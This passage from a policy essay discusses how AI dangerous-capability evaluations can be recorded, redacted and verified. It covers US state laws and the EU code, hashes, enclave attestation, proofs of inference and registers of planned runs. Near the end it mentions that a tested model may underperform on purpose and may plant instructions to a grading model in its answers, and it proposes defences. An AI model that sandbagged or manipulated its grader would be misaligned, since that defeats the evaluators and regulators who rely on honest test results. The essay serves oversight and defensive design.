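The same deception would not count as an incident if it happened during a test designed to provoke it. A score of 71 on the virus questions wouldn't count either, because the other kinds of incident all involve actual harm. Most hazardous evaluation findings therefore never reach the state as incident reports. Large developers must, however, send the office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

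The public can't obtain either kind of document through a records request. This avoids the problem that arose in 2012, when anyone could have requested the full bird flu papers from a federal agency. The office and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first strongly consider the risks to security and trade secrets.

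From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be difficult with so few developers. If the report mentions one stolen model, journalists may be able to work out whose it was, and removing enough detail to prevent that may leave little more than a count of incidents. Even a count would have some use, because an employee who knew of an incident could infer from a count of zero that the company had not reported it or that the office had not reviewed the report. SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling such incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law and report it to the attorney general.

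### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's redaction rule almost word for word. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The first annual summary is due in 2028. The final law does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out.

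The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same grounds for redaction but adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor must be able to read unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

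The audit covers the part of the law that contains the redaction rule, so an auditor could object to an unnecessary redaction. But the developer may then redact the auditor's report before publishing it or sending it to the state. The attorney general can request the report but is entitled only to a redacted copy. A private firm that the developer chooses and pays can therefore read more than the officials who enforce the law. This makes leaks from government less likely, but the state must depend on the auditor to notice a problem and on the developer not to redact the auditor's criticism.

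The EU relies more on its regulator. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies providing the most advanced models. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), such a company gives a full model report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The company publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out sensitive details.

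| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redacting public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Same as California | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Who routinely receives the unredacted text | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | The auditor, who may only be allowed to read it on site | The AI Office |
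| How long the developer must keep it | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years; the audit report for as long as a model is in use plus 5 years | 10 years after release, for descriptions of tests and safeguards |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |

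California guarantees the public a summary, but the state does not routinely see what the developer removed from it. In the EU, the regulator receives the full report, though the public may receive nothing. A law could require both a public summary and a full report to the regulator, so that an official could check the summary against the full text.

The maximum American fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face it. The EU's maximum would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. The Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules since 2 August 2026. In all three American states, smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the main penalties for not reporting apply only to large developers.

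### Federal tests with unpublished results

The US government also tests advanced models under a voluntary arrangement with developers. On 4 August, Axios reported that the White House would not release its updated framework for these tests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not learn which companies take part, what criteria the testers use, who gets early access to the models or what the results are.

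The Cato Institute accepts that the government should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model. It warns that people may attribute an approval to political favouritism and be just as suspicious of a restriction. It also asks whether a developer would still be liable for harm if it made a false safety claim and the government approved the model anyway.

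This criticism is convincing. Developers might train their models to pass a published test, but the government could prevent that by keeping the questions private and publishing only the criteria. For each test, it could also publish the date, the developer's name and a salted hash of the full result. That would reveal nothing dangerous and would stop the government or the developer from later denying that the test took place or changing the result.

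### Whether to require a hash

None of the three state laws requires a developer to publish a hash of the unredacted text, and neither does the EU code. If a developer redacts a passage in 2027 and the attorney general demands it in 2030, the developer could rewrite the passage before handing it over, and nobody could tell. A salted hash of each passage, placed in an outside log on the day of publication, would expose the change. The EU needs this less because the AI Office has its own copy, but a hash would let everyone else confirm later that the copy is the original.

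Legislators have some reasons to hesitate. Falsifying evidence is already a crime, and an honest company could fail the check by converting the file to a new format or losing the salt. Hash functions can also become insecure over time, so a law that named one might become outdated.

The practical problems are easy to solve if the developer keeps the exact file and its salt, and a regulator chooses the hash function and updates it when necessary. Criminal law deters falsification much better when investigators can detect it. New York could act first, because its legislature has authorised the new office to consider additional publication requirements without another vote. The files should leave out staff names, since European regulators treat a hash of personal data as personal data.

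### Whether to require an independent check

Only Illinois requires an independent audit, and its law doesn't specifically require the auditor to report on redactions. A New York bill would require an outside verifier to report each year on whether the developer's redactions comply with the law and whether its public statements match the verifier's findings. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, a legislative tracker's page on the bill, includes its text. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish a summary within 60 days, omitting any information that would endanger security or trade secrets. State officials could inspect the unredacted report. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill in May 2026, and it is still in committee.

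He argues in his memo that, without verification, disputes over compliance take place in the press and the attorney general may lack the resources to investigate every company. He compares the proposal to the financial statement audits companies already undergo.

The comparison is weaker for dangerous findings, because an accountant doesn't need to judge whether a passage about a virus would help a terrorist. Few people can make that judgement, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an early draft of SB 53 would have delayed annual audits until 2030 to give the new profession time to grow, but the final law dropped the audits.

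Checking only the redactions could also make reports worse. If an auditor examines every redaction but not what the developer left out, the company's lawyers will prefer omission to redaction. The auditor should therefore also see the underlying test records and assess whether the public report represents them fairly. This would cost more, but if there are too few experts to check every model, it would be better to start with a few high-risk models than to have no check.

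### Whether secrecy should expire

These laws set no date by which a developer must publish what it has redacted. The five-year rule sets only a minimum period for keeping the text, after which the developer may delete it, even if the model is still in use and no one has yet had a reason to ask for the text. A redaction meant to protect a secret temporarily can therefore lead to the permanent loss of the evidence.

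An expiry date would suit trade secrets best, because most lose value with time. But some would remain valuable, and companies could claim compensation for forced disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, but that a company has a much weaker claim if it submits data knowing that the government may later disclose it. A legislature would therefore be less likely to owe compensation if it announced the expiry date in advance and applied it only to future documents.

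The law could set a different rule for each ground for redaction, because a fixed publication date would be reckless for instructions that remain dangerous. Developers might have to publish trade secrets after three years unless they could show that disclosure would still cause harm, and security flaws once they had fixed them. Every two years, an outside expert would review redactions made for public safety. The developer would have to keep each redacted passage until it published the passage or the reviewer agreed that it could be destroyed.

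## Recording a test inside trusted hardware

A hash in a public log doesn't show that a test took place as the developer reports. Trusted hardware can provide some of this evidence by running the test in a sealed area of a processor and signing a statement of what ran there. A developer and an outside evaluator can then rely on the same result without showing each other the model or the questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for such a system and a small prototype.

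### What the chip signs

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't look into. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops other programs from changing it. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside it and signs that hash with a secret key built into the hardware. The software can add its own data, such as the hash of a model, to this signed statement, which is called an attestation.

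Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks for anyone who receives an attestation. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the hash must match software the reader trusts, and the attestation must contain a fresh random number so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. Readers can't tell from a hash alone what the software does, so Schnabl and colleagues would publish the enclave's software and build instructions. Anyone could then build the software and check that its hash matches.

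### From a sealed model to a public score

The design has three steps:

1. If the model is too large to test, an enclave compresses it and signs a statement linking the full and compressed versions. Developers can skip this step.
2. A new enclave receives the model from the developer, and the questions and grading program from the evaluator, all encrypted. It runs the test and sends the score to a public log, with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
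3. When somebody later uses the model, another enclave checks the model's hash against the log before answering. Each answer comes with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals:

| Goal | How the design meets it |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code |
| Audit verifiability | The attestation ties the score to an approved version of the test |
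| Confidentiality | The weights and the questions stay encrypted outside the enclave |
| Transparency | A public log holds the hashes and attestations, and anyone can rebuild the software |
| Statelessness | Each session starts with empty memory, so nothing remains from an earlier one |
| Output verifiability | Users can check which model wrote each answer |

The evaluator shares its questions only with the regulator, which approves the test in advance, so the developer can't train the model on the questions. The evaluator never sees the model's weights, and the company that operates the machine can't see the questions or the weights.

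In the published pseudocode for the second step, the enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, which it publishes separately. An operator could replace the score and the signature would still be valid. According to the paper's main text, the attestation covers the score too, so the omission is probably a mistake. Adding the score to the signed data would fix it.

### Cost and accuracy of the prototype

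The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in an Amazon enclave. The enclave had little memory, so they compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which cover news summaries, multiple-choice questions and messages that may provoke toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU).

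| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

By the prices in the paper's table, the prototype's enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for the ordinary processor, not the enclave. Most of the difference comes from using a processor rather than a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times. Nvidia's H100 already supports enclaves, but when they wrote, an enclave could not span several GPUs, which the largest models require.

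The compressed model scored about the same outside the enclave, so the enclave itself doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. The researchers attribute the 7.5-point gap to compression and a shorter context (the amount of text the model can process at once). In a test for dangerous abilities, such a loss could matter more than the cost, because a compressed model that answers fewer virology questions correctly looks safer than the full one.

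### The virus evaluation in an enclave

In the hypothetical virus evaluation, the developer and the outside evaluator would build the enclave's software themselves and check its hash. The developer would then send the encrypted weights, and the evaluator would send the 100 questions, the answer key and the prompts that worked best during elicitation. The enclave would run the questions five times and grade the answers.

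The enclave would output a signed statement and encrypted copies of the full transcripts. The statement would contain the five scores and the hashes of the model, the code, the questions and the transcripts, and would go into an append-only log. The hashes of the questions and transcripts would need salts. The encrypted transcripts would go to a chosen custodian, perhaps a government institute, and only the custodian could read them. The custodian's key would have to be part of the software both sides checked, or somebody could redirect the transcripts.

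The original design has no custodian. It releases only an overall score, and the transcripts disappear when the enclave shuts down. This is the safest way to handle dangerous text, but nobody could later find faulty questions or grading errors, which are both common in AI benchmarks. The virologists also need to read the transcripts before giving a verdict. They would read them on the custodian's premises and sign their "yes" together with the transcripts' hash, so that outsiders know which transcripts they judged.

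Every log entry should be the same size. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, points out that records of varying length leak information about their contents. If the log held encrypted transcripts, a long one would suggest that the model had answered the virus questions and a short one that it had refused.

If each of the 500 answers were 1,000 tokens long, the whole test would take about three days and cost $29 on the prototype, or take 41 minutes and cost 60 cents on the GPU. Both are affordable, but the prototype's model is far smaller than any whose knowledge of virology would be a concern. Elicitation is also harder to keep confidential than the final runs, because testers have to read the model's answers to improve their prompts and will therefore see dangerous text whatever hardware they use.

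### A hash for every model, and a schedule for opening the archive

An August 2026 proposal would make records like these routine. Every deployed version of a model would have a hash in its public name, because companies can change a model without renaming it. Developers would run the tests for their system cards in trusted hardware, which would record the complete transcripts. They would also place an exact copy of the deployed model in escrow with a third party, which would release it under conditions agreed beforehand. One possible condition is that publicly available models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks. Outsiders could then check the model against its hash and rerun the tests.

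Rerunning a test exactly requires more than the model and the prompts. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that a model's output can change with the software and with which requests a server processes together, and that one different token changes everything after it. The record therefore also needs the chip type, the software versions, the random seed and the number of requests processed together at each step, all of which take up very little space.

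The release condition is the weakest part of the plan, because somebody has to decide when public models have caught up. A developer that wants to keep its model private can always find a test on which that model still leads. Requiring public models to catch up on every risk could also delay release for a long time. If there are five tracked risks and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting the condition within three years, the chance that all five do is only 33%. Releasing the transcripts for each risk as soon as it meets the condition would avoid holding them all back, but the model itself could not be released until every risk had met it.

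Even a fair comparison of models doesn't establish whether a transcript is safe. A public model may give ten different answers about a failed virus culture, and a criminal may not know which one works until they see a transcript that experts have marked as correct. The custodian should therefore treat the condition as a reason to review a transcript rather than as permission to publish it.

The developer should name the decision-maker before the test, when nobody knows whether the results will be embarrassing. An outside evaluator could run the same sealed questions on public models once a year and publish the scores. The decryption key could be split into three parts, held by the developer, the evaluator and a regulator, with any two parts enough to open the archive. The developer could then neither block nor make a release alone. However, a thief would need to steal only two parts.

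### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer. In the prototype, Amazon both made the chip and operated the machine. A cryptographic proof of inference avoids this need for trust because it shows by mathematics alone that a particular model produced a particular reply. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered such proofs prohibitively expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a working system, FlashProve, on 2 November.

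FlashProve first commits to the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. For each reply, it then generates a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, one H100 GPU handled about 110 tokens a second, so proving the 500 answers of the virus test would take about an hour and a quarter.

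Solberg's own system, Sable, proves longer texts and checks the random sampling used to generate them, which FlashProve doesn't. A proof for 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model costs 6.4 cents. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so it suits open models.

| | Enclave prototype | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead compared with ordinary GPU use | About 48 times | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
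| Longest context tested, in tokens | 8,192 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
| Keeps weights secret from the checker | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps questions secret from the developer | Yes | No | No |

The overheads are only roughly comparable, because the enclave's figure is a ratio of prices and the others measure computing time on different GPUs. The last row matters most for a private test. Whoever makes a proof needs both the weights and the prompt, so a developer that proves its own model's answers has to see the questions. The checker needs to read the prompt and the reply, so only the custodian and the people it admits can check the virus transcripts.

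FlashProve's length limit is also a problem. The RNA task in Anthropic's system card gave the model a million tokens, almost a thousand times that limit. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the next token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. According to Solberg, a truncated reply will pass as a complete one. A developer could therefore remove the end of an answer, which might contain the useful laboratory step.

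Both systems also prove the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while servers normally use rounded decimals. FlashProve's version ranks a different next token first from the 16-bit model at 7% to 9% of positions, and Sable's does so at about 14%. The proof therefore covers a model that is similar, but not identical, to the one customers use. A developer could address this by running the dangerous-capability test on both versions and reporting both scores.

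*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proposes checking random samples of the computation that the server performed, allowing for rounding. By default, this method accepts a reply even if just under half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. If at least half is wrong, the probability that 105 samples all miss the problem is at most 2^-105. Song assumes that a cheat can retry 2^64 times, as contestants did with Google's quantum test, which still leaves a chance of only about 2^-41. The method would catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it isn't strict enough for the virus test, because a developer could change just the few sentences that make an answer dangerous. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth takes about 6.6 times as many samples.

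These systems are new and may contain bugs like those in Google's checking program. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to verify the protocol, but doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite three attacks. BadRAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same location, so an attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address. Heckler interrupts the processor at chosen moments. CipherLeaks lets an attacker infer secrets from changes in the encrypted memory. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, and readers can then reject attestations from the old version.

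A permanent log makes such a flaw harder to deal with. If someone discovers in 2029 that a chip from 2026 was insecure, every attestation from that chip becomes doubtful, including genuine ones. An independent timestamp would show which entries predate the published attack, but a criminal or a government may have known about the flaw earlier. The log's operator could add a withdrawal notice to the affected entries, and the custodian could compare the transcripts with a new run.

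Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several manufacturers' chips, so that a forger would have to break all of them. This makes the weights and the questions harder to keep secret, because breaking any one chip could expose them. For example, if each of three chips has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, independently of the others, there is a 0.1% chance that all three are flawed but a 27% chance that at least one is. A hazardous test should therefore run on one well-protected machine. As a further check, the custodian could ask for a cryptographic proof of some of the answers, chosen at random after the test, when letting the developer see those questions would do less harm.

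### Runs that never reach the log

A developer can run a test five times, get an accurate signed attestation from an enclave each time, and publish only the one that suits it. The design gives little protection against this. Each enclave starts with empty memory, so it has no record of how many times the test has already run. The researchers also exclude attacks that only stop the system from working, so the operator could read an unwelcome score on its way to the log and disconnect the machine.

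A register of planned runs would fix most of this. Before the test, the developer would enter hashes of the model, questions and code, along with the number of runs, the scoring rule, the result that would count as dangerous, and a deadline. Each planned run would get a number, and the enclave would not start without an unused one. By the deadline, every number would need a score or a public explanation. Like a clinical trial registry, the register couldn't force a developer to report, but it would let anyone count the missing results.

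The enclave would also need to log a salted hash of the score and receive the log's signed receipt before revealing the score. An operator could still cut the power, but would have to do so without knowing whether the result was good or bad. One failed run would be unremarkable, but if three of five failed, outsiders would have good reason to ask for a new test on another machine.

Plans can be sensitive too, so the public entry could contain only the developer's name, the number of runs, the deadline and a salted hash of the full plan. A regulator would hold the plan itself until the model's release.

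The register wouldn't show that a developer had practised on its own computers with similar questions and entered a plan only when it liked the results. Sealed questions make this practice less useful because the developer can't try the real ones beforehand.

### The wrong model

A register also permanently records which model the developer promised to test, but people may be using a different one. Pogorelec describes FlashProve as a way for an evaluator to check whether the two match. The third step of Attestable Audits does the same with hardware if the developer serves the model from enclaves, which adds cost to every reply.

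Both methods compare hashes, which are a poor measure of how similar two models are. A tiny update changes the hash completely, even if the model behaves as before. Two services can also run weights with the same hash but differ greatly in how dangerous they are, for example if only one has a filter that blocks questions about viruses. The record should therefore include hashes of the filters, hidden instructions and tools as well as the weights.

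The virus evaluation tested a version of the model without safety training, so its hash cannot match the released model's. The developer would need an attestation that the released model came from the tested one, like the statement that links a compressed model to the full version. Safety training takes much more computing than compression, and nobody has shown that running all of it inside an enclave would be practical. Until someone does, the evaluator could run a smaller test on the released version and log both results. Even a perfect link would prove only where the released model came from, not what it can do, because training can add abilities as well as remove them.

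### A bad test with a perfect record

Trusted hardware can faithfully record a useless test. Bicakci, whose system would leave the final funding decision to a human panel, writes, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." Likewise, the attestation for an AI evaluation will still be valid if the virus questions are too easy, the answer key is wrong or the testers made little effort to draw out the model's abilities.

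A model can also distort its own test by deliberately underperforming, a behavior Schnabl and colleagues mention. If a second model grades the answers, the tested model could include instructions to the grader in its reply. Bicakci discusses the same problem in grant applications, where applicants can hide instructions in white text, and proposes that the system remove hidden text and report suspicious passages. An enclave could do both for answers before grading, and the custodian could then check the flagged answers by hand.

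A register helps here only if someone competent reads the plan before the test. A virologist who saw the sealed questions in February could object that they test textbook knowledge, and the developer couldn't dismiss the objection as a reaction to the score. The reviewer's opinion should go into the log before the first run. If the developer uses the weak questions anyway, readers will see the objection and its date next to the attested result.
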